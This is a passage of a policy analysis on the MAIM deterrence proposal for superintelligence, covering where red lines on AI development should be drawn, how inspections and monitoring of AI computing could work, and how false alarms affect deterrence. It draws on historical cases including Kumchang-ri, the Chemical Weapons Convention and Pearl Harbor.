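Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors unaided. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM writing on behalf of the paper gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research, and says this "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think leaves rivals plenty of time.

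MIRI replies that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that a government that waited for one would be acting at about the last possible moment. On the figures above, "months to years" covers very different situations. A government that needs five months to respond would have plenty of time if the recursion took two years, would have one month to notice it if it took six months, and could not respond in time if it took three months.

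Rivals may also struggle to tell when a recursion has begun. MIRI expects AI to speed up research smoothly, so a developer could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. Delaney answers that a vague line can still deter. NATO has never specified exactly what would get a Russian aircraft shot down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. But a vague line is less useful for deciding whether a rival has crossed it than for deterring the rival, and a government counting the months needs to know when to start counting.

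MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at activities that outsiders can see long before recursive self-improvement, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines in general. One warned that setting them too early could handicap beneficial development. Another said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent.

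That second remark describes the drawback of an earlier warning, which is weaker evidence of danger. A government could be almost certain that a company had gathered more chips than the rules allowed and still think it very unlikely that the company was building anything dangerous. An early line therefore suits inspections and sanctions, which need the extra months to work and do little damage if the company turns out to be harmless. A late line gives better evidence of danger but may leave time only for sabotage.

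The two sides are closer than their exchanges suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, and say that inspections and other transparency measures would then help states commit to earlier lines. MIRI objects that this is circular, because rivals are supposed to win inspections by threatening to punish violations, which they can't detect without inspections. It thinks the only way out is to threaten assets not clearly linked to dangerous AI, which states would have good reason to resist as blackmail. A line drawn at chip factories and large data centres largely avoids this problem, since satellites and sales records already reveal most of them.

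## How a suspicion is confirmed or cleared

A government that suspects a secret AI project can ask to inspect it, while investigators of a completed cyberattack have only the traces the intruders left. A project still under way has staff who can answer questions, records that should agree with one another, and chips that will still be running next month.

### From a private question to permanent monitoring

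A cautious government would begin with the mildest check and go further only if doubts remained. Every check gives something away on both sides.

| Check | What the accuser reveals | What the accused reveals | What a refusal proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | That it has noticed something | Only what it chooses to say | Very little |
| Demand for records | Which chips, sites or payments interest it | Purchases, customers, computing logs | Little if the records contain trade secrets, more if it won't even give a chip count |
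| Interviews | Whom it considers important | Whatever the staff know, including lawful secrets | Little |
| Challenge inspection | Which site it suspects, and of what | Layout, equipment and capacity | A good deal, if a treaty requires access and protects secrets |
| Continuous monitoring | What it would count as a violation | Working habits, month after month | Little at the outset, a great deal if the accused expels monitors it had accepted |

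Asking a suspected government privately takes little effort, and the accuser need not reveal its evidence. In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly told North Korean officials that the United States knew about their secret uranium enrichment programme, without showing them specific evidence. According to Froscher's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), they vigorously denied it. The next day, to the Americans' surprise, a senior official admitted it in ambiguous terms.

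Written declarations are more useful than denials because inspectors can compare them with other evidence. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The agency took samples, which American experts helped to evaluate, and the results did not fit the declaration. Similarly, if a company declares 40,000 AI chips, inspectors can compare that number with the seller's invoices.

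Interviews are harder to arrange fairly. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. But if that country's government was running the secret project, the researcher would have to decide whether to tell the truth with its officials listening.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt if many innocent owners would also refuse. In the search of 200 candidates, a site that investigators had flagged once had a 15 per cent chance of being guilty. Suppose 90 per cent of guilty owners would refuse, along with 60 per cent of innocent owners, who have trade secrets to protect. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt only to about 21 per cent. If just 10 per cent of innocent owners would refuse, it rises to about 62 per cent. An accuser therefore learns more from a refusal when an innocent owner could easily have granted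 the request.

Expelling monitors is stronger evidence, but it may come late. The IAEA had seals on North Korea's frozen plutonium plants until North Korea cut them in December 2002. By the end of June 2003, North Korea had recovered enough plutonium for four or five weapons.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze those plants, at Yongbyon, in return for fuel oil and two new reactors less useful for weapons. While IAEA inspectors watched Yongbyon, American intelligence agencies looked for secret work elsewhere in the country. The Defense Intelligence Agency expected to find some. Its director had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme "despite any agreement it signs to the contrary". Froscher, a former CIA analyst, thinks this conviction probably helped lead the agency to conclude in 1998 that a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri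 was a copy of Yongbyon. Not everyone in the other agencies agreed.

The suspicion reached the press that August, when the Los Angeles Times reported in *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* that intelligence analysts believed North Korea was building either a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, and would need two to six years to finish it.

The site did look suspicious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, reports in *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* that workers had dug out a vast amount of soil, and that some observers took the dams and pipeline for a reactor's cooling system. Quinones, who had run the State Department's North Korea desk and travelled widely in the country, offered a more ordinary explanation in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He said North Korea relied on underground facilities for all sorts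 of purposes, and urged the United States to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

North Korea at first said the tunnels were for storing food, and demanded $300 million for a look inside. The American negotiator, Charles Kartman, went to Pyongyang in November but did not get access. He said there was "compelling evidence" that the site was for nuclear-related activities, as CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War* reported. The United States warned that a refusal would endanger the 1994 agreement, and some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. North Korea dropped its demand for cash in December. On 16 March 1999 it agreed to a visit in May and another a year later.

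Accounts differ on what the United States gave North Korea in return for inspections. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States had not agreed to compensate North Korea. GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), by auditors who work for Congress, reports that Washington, as a step towards better relations, offered 100,000 tonnes of food for labourers on public works, while American charities supplied seed potatoes. The auditors also cite Congress's researchers, who wrote that North Korea had obtained at least 500,000 tons of food in return for inspections. Froscher puts the amount at 400,000 tons, the size of a donation that Albright announced the day before the inspectors arrived.

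The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reports that American officials publicly denied that food aid had anything to do with politics, but clearly connected it with access when speaking on background. The donation brought American food aid for the year to 600,000 tons. NTI values that much food at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded in cash. But the United States had given 500,000 tons in 1998 without inspecting anything, so North Korea might have received most of the food anyway.

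According to the State Department's account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), a team of fourteen spent three days at the site. They measured and filmed every underground area, crossing the complex several times on routes they had planned themselves. Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that equipment had ever been installed. In June the United States announced that the site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor.

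Sceptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment before the visit, because satellites had detected more vehicles and people than usual, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, replied that construction was not far enough along for such equipment to have arrived. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) also reports him saying that there had been nothing to hide. The site's measurements were better evidence than its emptiness, because North Korea could have removed machinery but could not have reshaped the rock. Inspectors of a data centre would not have that reassurance, since a developer could remove its chips by lorry and leave halls that still had the right power and cooling.

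The visit could not show what would happen to the tunnels later. According to the summary in FAS's *Kumchangni*, the Americans warned that the site could support a reactor or a reprocessing plant after substantial modifications. A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

The team also could not clear the rest of North Korea. By the late 1990s American officials were worried about signs that the country was obtaining centrifuge technology from Pakistan, and Kelly raised this programme in 2002. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had been right that North Korea would not stop, even though his agency was wrong about the tunnels.

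North Korea's state news agency gloated that the visit had put the United States "in an embarrassing position", and Froscher agrees that it embarrassed the intelligence agencies. Still, the false alarm ended with a visit to empty tunnels. If the United States had acted on Kartman's "compelling evidence" instead, it might have bombed them. The delay is worrying for AI. Nine months passed between the press reports and the visit, and a six-month project would have finished well before anyone got in.

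### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was meant to avoid this kind of haggling. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused member has no right to refuse. Scher noted in June 2026 that no member had ever demanded such an inspection.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts worked through an imaginary case. The United States suspects a 700-acre chemical complex in the country of Erehwon of violating the convention. An American doctor has met a worker who says the complex makes "gas warfare agents", an intercepted telephone call concerns a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. The American request for an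 inspection gives the location, the suspected violations and the name of an observer, but doesn't mention the doctor or the telephone call.

The 41-member Executive Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Once on site, the inspectors have 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to more.

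MIRI's draft AI agreement requires its council to consent before an inspection, so the United States or China might be able to veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require its council's advance consent, which is much better for an accuser who needs an inspection by a deadline.

Yet governments have avoided requesting inspections. Tucker attributes their reluctance to politics, the wish to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. In 2002 the United States was accusing Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba was accusing the United States, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection. An inspection might also fail to prove the accusation. Tucker thought inspectors were more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which the accused could dispute, than evidence as clear as filled munitions.

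The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), settled many problems more quietly. According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, it treated many missing declarations and laws as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help instead of making accusations. Trapp, who spent 13 years at the OPCW, thinks this approach worked well until the sarin and chlorine attacks in the Syrian war. Special missions investigated those attacks, and even then no government invoked its right to a challenge inspection.

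The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. The coalition had a legal way to look inside a suspected site, but attacked without using it. Members of an AI agreement might likewise sabotage a suspected project without inspecting it first, if both options were available.

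When the right to request an inspection goes unused, the first request would also look like an extraordinary accusation. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving every party a fixed number of short-notice inspections to request each year and expecting it to use them all. A suspected party would then learn little from being chosen.

### Proving that something does not exist

Once an accusation is public, people tend to expect the accused to disprove it, as they did with Iraq before the war. This is partly reasonable because the accused has the records and controls the buildings, but it can show inspectors a hundred harmless sites without proving that it has no prohibited one elsewhere. Cooperation can also count against the accused. When Britain practised challenge inspections on its own government facilities, inspectors became suspicious of hosts who were too helpful, because they felt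 they were being steered.

North Korea could show that a particular set of tunnels contained no reactor, but it could not have shown that there was no secret weapons work anywhere in the country (and there probably was some). An accuser who wants an answer should therefore ask about something limited, such as where 10,000 missing chips are, or what a certain cluster was computing in March. The accuser should also say beforehand what answer would be enough, because otherwise the accused can answer one question after another and never be cleared.

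The chemical convention lets a member ask the Executive Council to help clear up doubts about its own conduct, which is useful if the member is innocent. However, Trapp describes the final judgement as a political process. Inspectors establish the facts and governments decide what they mean, but the convention is vague about who finally determines whether a member has complied. A country with few allies on the council might give inspectors everything they wanted and still not be cleared.

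Evidence good enough to persuade others may expose the accuser's source. Satellite images are relatively easy to share. In 1992 the United States gave the IAEA pictures of what seemed to be camouflaged nuclear waste sites near Yongbyon. The agency asked to inspect them, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than agree. An informant is much easier to expose. If only six people know that a laboratory has a hidden computing cluster, even asking about it could reveal to the laboratory that one of them has talked.

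The accuser could ask to inspect ten sites, including the suspected one, so that the request doesn't point to the informant. This would inconvenience nine other owners, and the list would have to look natural. The accuser could also show its evidence only to a small technical body, if it trusted that body more than governments usually trust one another.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

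Even two governments that both want an agreement may be unable to agree on inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if

access the watcher needs ≤ access the watched can safely give

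*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI. Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this, the monitors would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work.

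Missile silos are relatively easy to monitor because they stay in one place and have no civilian use. Fermenters are much harder because they can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and visiting inspectors may see valuable commercial secrets. Daley places large AI clusters somewhere between the two. They are big and visible from outside, but the same machines can run both lawful and forbidden work.

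Daley argues that better technology can make it harder to agree on access, even if it lets monitors learn more from less data, because the tools that find a forbidden training run in the data can find other secrets there too. As an invented example, suppose access runs from 0 to 100, the monitor needs at least 40 and the monitored party can safely give up to 60. They can agree on anything from 40 to 60. Better analysis might reduce what the monitor needs to 30, but if it also makes the data so revealing that the monitored party can safely give only 25, no agreement is possible. If the safe limit fell only to 55, the range would grow. Daley shows how better monitoring could narrow the room for agreement, but not that it usually does.

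The watched party also has to consider that it can't take back the data it shares today, and that a rival can store that data and analyse it in five years with AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Politics can then lead the watcher to claim to need more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept; Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. In an AI negotiation, opponents of an agreement could cite every conceivable way of cheating as proof that it was unverifiable. Stricter checks would answer them but expose more secrets.

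Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to build the monitoring system so that it reveals whether the inspected party is complying and as little else as possible, and so that the inspected party can verify this. Researchers have reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow verification tasks. Whether anyone could do so for a whole agreement, against a hostile state, "remains conjecture". Daley expects only to slow the problem down, not to eliminate it.

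### Whether threats can produce inspections

Under MAIM, governments would get inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state that needs inspections to detect violations can't credibly threaten to punish them until it has those inspections.

The MAIM paper proposes inspections so that states "need not rely on espionage alone", which implies that espionage comes first. Spies would only have to find enough to make a threat believable, and inspectors could then settle whether the suspicion was right. This works if spies can find the important projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume. But if the spying is poor, states will often threaten innocent developers, and a guilty developer may doubt that anyone has noticed it.

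Kumchang-ri gives some support to the case for MAIM. The United States got inspectors into the tunnels on the basis of satellite images and a theory that proved mistaken. Its leverage came from an agreement that North Korea wanted to keep, and probably from food aid, rather than from a threat to destroy the site. MIRI also sees promise in combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. A rival that has something to lose by refusing inspections can be persuaded to accept them without a threat of sabotage. MIRI warns that transparency obtained by coercion would need the closest scrutiny, since the rival would have every reason to show as little as possible.

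### Which checks on AI computing are ready

Of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists, some rest on long practice and others need technology that doesn't yet work well enough.

| What inspectors want to check | What they could do now | What is still research |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site has | Count them and compare the total with sales records | Finding small hidden clusters reliably |
| What the staff are doing | Interview them, read their records, place auditors in the company | Reliable lie detection |
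| What the chips have computed | Demand usage logs | Hardware that proves the logs are genuine without exposing how the model was trained |
| Whether code contains forbidden research | Have human experts read it, at the cost of exposing trade secrets | AI reviewers that report only violations and that nobody can trick |

Resident auditors are probably the most useful of the checks that are ready to use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a similar arrangement since 1978, with full-time inspectors stationed at every US nuclear power plant. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. This would cost almost nothing, and each signatory would know that at least four colleagues could expose a lie. Both measures work only for organisations that inspectors already know about.

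Companies already use AI code review to find bugs and security flaws, so it is closer to being ready than readers may infer from the table. The difficulty is making sure that developers submit all their code and that nobody has manipulated the reviewing system.

Governments could start testing the missing technology before they reach any agreement. The scientists who designed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban spent two decades developing and testing their methods, much of that time before the treaty existed. Daley thinks that pace would be too slow for AI, and proposes short rounds of tests in which chip makers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and independent scientists measure what each system detects, what information it leaks, and how quickly it gives a warning.

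## What early warnings are worth when some prove false

Some warnings will be wrong however well governments test their monitoring. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings about secret AI projects and 15 are true, the same proportion as among the sites flagged once in the search of 200 candidates. With the invented costs used earlier to compare responses, the result depends on how the government responds to each warning.

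| Response to all 100 warnings | Gain from the 15 true ones | Loss from the 85 false ones | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 15 × 50 = 750 | 85 × 1 = 85 | +665 |
| Sanctions | 15 × 80 = 1,200 | 85 × 20 = 1,700 | −500 |
| Sabotage | 15 × 100 = 1,500 | 85 × 300 = 25,500 | −24,000 |

A government that can respond only with sabotage would do best to ignore these warnings, so they are worth nothing to it. A government that can inspect sites should want them even though most are false. In the search of 200 sites, inspecting the twelve or so flagged ones gains about 80 units. Perfect warnings would gain 100, while inspecting all 200 without warnings would lose 98. The flawed warnings provide about four-fifths of the value of perfect ones. A government that already has them may therefore gain more from negotiating access for inspectors than from buying better satellites.

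The calculation leaves out the after-effects of warnings. A warning can change how officials treat the next one, what the suspect does, and what other countries decide to build.

### False alarms and the next warning

The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and these make officials slower to react. He thought leaders who had been warned usually made the worst mistakes, and the people who collected the information rarely did.

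Israel's experience in 1973 fits his argument. That spring, Israel raised its state of alert, at considerable expense, in response to Egyptian military activity near the Suez Canal, but no attack came. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had thought war unlikely and seemed to have been right. He was still sceptical when Egyptian troops massed again that autumn, and Israel had called up few of its reservists by the time Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

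Officials can reason correctly and still lose faith in a good warning system. Suppose an official thinks a new system is equally likely to be good, with 15 per cent of its warnings true, or poor, with 1 per cent true. The official should then give the first warning an 8 per cent chance of being true. If the first ten warnings are false, the chance for the next one falls to about 3.5 per cent. After twenty false alarms it falls to 1.6 per cent, below the 2 per cent at which an inspection is worthwhile. Yet even a good system has a 20 per cent chance of starting with ten false alarms, and a 4 per cent chance of starting with twenty.

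An official who knew from earlier tests that 15 per cent of the warnings were true would expect runs of false alarms, and so would keep inspecting. This is another reason for an AI inspectorate to publish its expected rate of false alarms in advance. Publishing the rate would not stop the owners of innocent sites from losing patience with repeated inspections.

### When a correct warning looks false

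A developer that learns it is under suspicion may stop work and remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. The inspectors will then record a false alarm, even though the warning was correct and stopped the work. Iraq said it gave up its 1990 shortcut to a bomb because inspectors would have noticed. A government that had warned about the shortcut would have had little evidence that it was right.

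If ten of the 15 true warnings ended this way, inspectors would confirm only five, and the system would seem right 5 per cent of the time. If 14 did, it would seem right 1 per cent of the time. A government that judged the system by those results might close it down even though it had stopped 14 dangerous projects.

Israel's alert in the spring of 1973 shows how hard it can be to tell a false warning from one that prevented an attack. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later wrote that he had been bluffing. But Israeli officers would have seen much the same thing, troops gathering and then dispersing, if he had planned a real attack and dropped it because Israel was ready.

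The same reasoning gives a government an excuse when its accusation proves groundless. It can always reply that the project must have stopped just in time, much as sceptics said that North Korea had emptied the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Investigators can test that reply by looking for signs that the project stopped. If a site's electricity use fell by 50 megawatts in the week after investigators privately asked about it, or its chips turned up for sale, the owner needs to explain why. If nothing changed and inspectors found nothing, the warning was probably false. Investigators can make this comparison only if they recorded the site's activity before they asked about it.

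Sabotage makes it even harder to learn from mistakes. A covert saboteur may never see inside the data centre, and an air strike destroys much of what an inspector would have examined. A government that relied on sabotage might therefore never learn how often its warnings were false.

### Races that began with a false belief

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, to warn President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and Germany did start a uranium project. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the project remained a small research effort while the United States began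 building entire towns for its own programme.

In late 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were in building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project after learning that Germany had given up, but nearly everyone else carried on. Britain and the United States had started their work out of fear of a German bomb, and spies' reports about it had helped persuade Stalin to start a Soviet programme, which led to a race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

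The "missile gap" began with less evidence. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that it might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that impression by boasting about his factories. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the mistaken estimate and partly because the armed services and members of Congress had other reasons to want them.

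A false alarm about a secret AI project could have the same effect. If one government announces that its rival is racing towards superintelligence, it will find it easier to fund its own project. The rival will then have a real project to worry about and may begin the one it was falsely accused of having. The original warning will then look correct, although it helped cause the project it described.

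This possibility lowers the value of the 100 warnings. Suppose each false alarm has some chance of provoking a new dangerous project that does 100 units of harm. If that chance is 5 per cent, the 85 false alarms cause another 425 units of harm on average, and the net gain from inspections falls from 665 units to 240. If it is above about 8 per cent, the government would be better off without the warnings. The government can reduce this risk by asking questions privately, since a public accusation is more likely to frighten other countries into a race.

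### The DeepSeek surprise

Governments can also receive good information and fail to act on it. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied what American officials knew before Japan attacked in December 1941. They were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one asking its Honolulu consulate to report where ships lay in the harbour. But they also had signs pointing to an attack on South-East Asia, a war with the Soviet Union or sabotage by people living in Hawaii. Wohlstetter called the clues to the real danger "signals" and the rest "noise", which are easy to tell apart only after the event.

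DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Both seemed to rival leading American models at much lower cost, and within days DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many American developers professed surprise.

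Yet the company had been operating openly. Chinese media had been publishing admiring profiles of it since 2023, describing its ambition to build AGI and its 1,950-square-metre office. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had published several articles about DeepSeek's capabilities. Some Pentagon employees were reportedly using its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs.

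Wohlstetter's argument applies to most of that list. Many Chinese start-ups had flattering press, large offices and ambitious founders, and analysts who raised the alarm about all of them would have been wrong nearly every time. SemiAnalysis's reports were better evidence because they were about DeepSeek's technical abilities. The Cipher Brief concedes that it is hard to know what the intelligence agencies had noticed, since most of their work is classified, but it infers from the politicians' surprise that nobody had explained what DeepSeek's progress meant. It also blames rules that make American analysts go through a lengthy approval process before talking to American technology companies, whose engineers might have told them.

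AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats DeepSeek as evidence that governments watch the wrong things. It recommends tracking new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as chips and data centres. Analysts could have done this with DeepSeek, which published its models and much of its method. A secret project would publish neither, so the case supports reading the technical literature more than it supports any method of finding hidden work. Officials determined not to miss another DeepSeek may also overcorrect by dismissing innocent explanations, as American analysts did with Iraq in 2002.

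### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

The analysis so far holds the number of guilty suspects fixed. But good warnings may also discourage people from starting a project, and bad ones may encourage them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows how this happens with cyberattacks.

Their model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets the opportunity to strike. The defender then receives a signal, which may be strong evidence against someone, weak evidence, or nothing unusual. It can perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one or blame the wrong attacker. Retaliating against the guilty party gives the defender a benefit y, which is less than 1. Retaliating against an innocent party gives it y − 1, which is a loss. The defender therefore retaliates against a suspect only if

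probability of guilt > 1 − y

This is the earlier threshold, F ÷ (F + B), where F, the loss from a mistaken response, is 1 − y and B, the gain from a correct one, is y.

The attacker compares what it would gain from an attack, x, with the cost of suffering retaliation, which the model sets at 1. It attacks if

x > chance of retaliation if it attacks − chance of retaliation if it doesn't

The threat of retaliation deters a potential attacker only to the extent that attacking makes retaliation more likely. If the defender would retaliate 90 per cent of the time after an attack and 5 per cent of the time when there had been none, attacking raises the chance of retaliation by 85 percentage points. If false alarms increased the chance of retaliation against an innocent party to 60 per cent, attacking would raise it by only 30 points, because holding back would give so little protection.

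The model's main result is that suspicion of one attacker emboldens the others. Suppose A and B each attack at 20 per cent of their opportunities, and their attacks look identical. After an attack, the defender should think each 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If A starts attacking at 60 per cent of its opportunities, A's share of the suspicion rises to 75 per cent and B's falls to 25 per cent. A defender that needs 40 per cent confidence to retaliate will no longer retaliate against B, so B attacks more often too.

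North Korea was an obvious suspect for cyberattacks after the Sony intrusion and other operations. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence exploited this in 2018, when it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea from North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues conclude that the United States can't deter its adversaries one at a time. If it concentrated on Russia and China, other countries would become bolder, and their attacks would give Russia and China more cover.

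Better detection doesn't always help the defender in this model.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never weaker |
| Detecting more attacks whose authors it identifies correctly | Never weaker |
| Detecting more attacks of every kind, while identifying culprits as well as before | Never weaker |
| Missing attacks entirely that it used to detect but couldn't attribute confidently enough to retaliate | Never weaker |
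| Detecting more attacks that are especially hard to attribute | Can be weaker |
| Refining evidence that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation | Can be weaker |

Detecting more attacks can backfire. In one example, Iran is the defender and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. One signal means there is a 76 per cent chance that Israel was responsible, and another can come only from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates after either. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce the same signal as Saudi attacks. It is no longer sure enough to retaliate after that signal, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. Some of these extra attacks produce the first signal, which makes Iran less sure that Israel is responsible when it sees that one. Eventually Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they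 can.

Less obviously, refining good evidence can encourage attacks. Suppose the United States retaliates fairly often when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a third of the attacks it detects. Finding the code proves North Korea's guilt, but when the code is absent, American officials now suspect a false alarm and hesitate to retaliate. In the model, North Korea responds by attacking in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

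A defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance, but not by simply promising to retaliate more. In one example, it does best to retaliate more often after its strongest signal and never after a weaker one. Retaliating more often after the strongest signal deters so many attacks that a larger share of the weaker signals are false alarms.

### What changes when the offence is a project

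The attacker's rule applies to AI projects with little change, since a developer also has to compare the risk of punishment with and without a forbidden project. Suppose investigators flag 90 per cent of guilty sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones, and the government punishes the owner of every flagged site. A forbidden project then raises the developer's chance of punishment by 85 percentage points. If developers adapt so well that investigators flag only 10 per cent of guilty sites, a project raises that chance by only five points. Developers would then go ahead with any project worth more than a twentieth of the penalty, and the government would still punish the owners of 5 per cent of innocent sites.

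The warning about refining good evidence applies here too. If an agreement introduced chips that kept tamper-proof records of their computations, officials might come to expect such records in every case and hesitate to act without them. A developer that managed to use older chips, which don't keep these records, would benefit from that hesitation.

Hiding behind another suspect is harder for an AI project than for a cyberattacker, because a data centre has a fixed location. Evidence against a site in Inner Mongolia doesn't lead anyone to suspect Brazil. Shifting suspicion works only with evidence that has no clear location, such as missing chips, computing power rented through intermediaries, or the accounts used for distillation. If everyone assumes that smuggled chips go to China, a buyer elsewhere can collect them fairly safely.

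One cheat can also shield others by taking up inspectors' time, because a serious investigation in one country leaves fewer inspectors for the rest. Economists have studied this effect as a cause of crime waves, in which each crime ties up police and makes the next one safer to commit. Baliga and colleagues point out that such models can have several stable outcomes, with different levels of crime under the same laws, whereas their own model always has one. An AI agreement with too few inspectors might therefore work well for years and then fail quickly once a few members began to cheat.

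The timing of the response also differs. In the model, the defender decides whether to retaliate after the harm has happened, so it is tempted to let the matter go and benefits from committing to be tougher. A government facing an unfinished project can still prevent the harm, which gives it a strong reason to act even without such a commitment. It may instead need to commit to holding back until it has checked the evidence.

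The model also leaves out inspections. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender will be tempted to use the milder weapon when unsure. A government that had to choose between punishments for a secret project might face the same problem, but an inspection helps it decide whether any punishment is justified. An ambiguous signal can be worse than none in the model, but inspectors looking for an AI project can at least use one to decide where to look.

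### The dispute over threatening sabotage

The debate over MAIM is largely about what governments will do with ambiguous warnings. The RAND researchers who criticised it expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", according to a passage Mazarr quotes from the earlier essay.

AI Frontiers gives four reasons why governments will see too little:

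- Chips and data centres are poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories and sites.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis.

The article describes two kinds of mistake a government might make. It might sabotage a rival that is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, or it might miss a new model design and end up dominated. The article also describes how fear could escalate. If each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first, even if neither is close to a breakthrough.

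The fourth reason, which usually gets too little attention, is that a spy who can see how far a laboratory has got can probably also steal its methods, and the laboratory can't tell which the spy came for. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States better track the inputs to AGI and performance thresholds, and also prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. Chinese officials who read those recommendations would have little reason to tolerate American spying as a contribution to stability.

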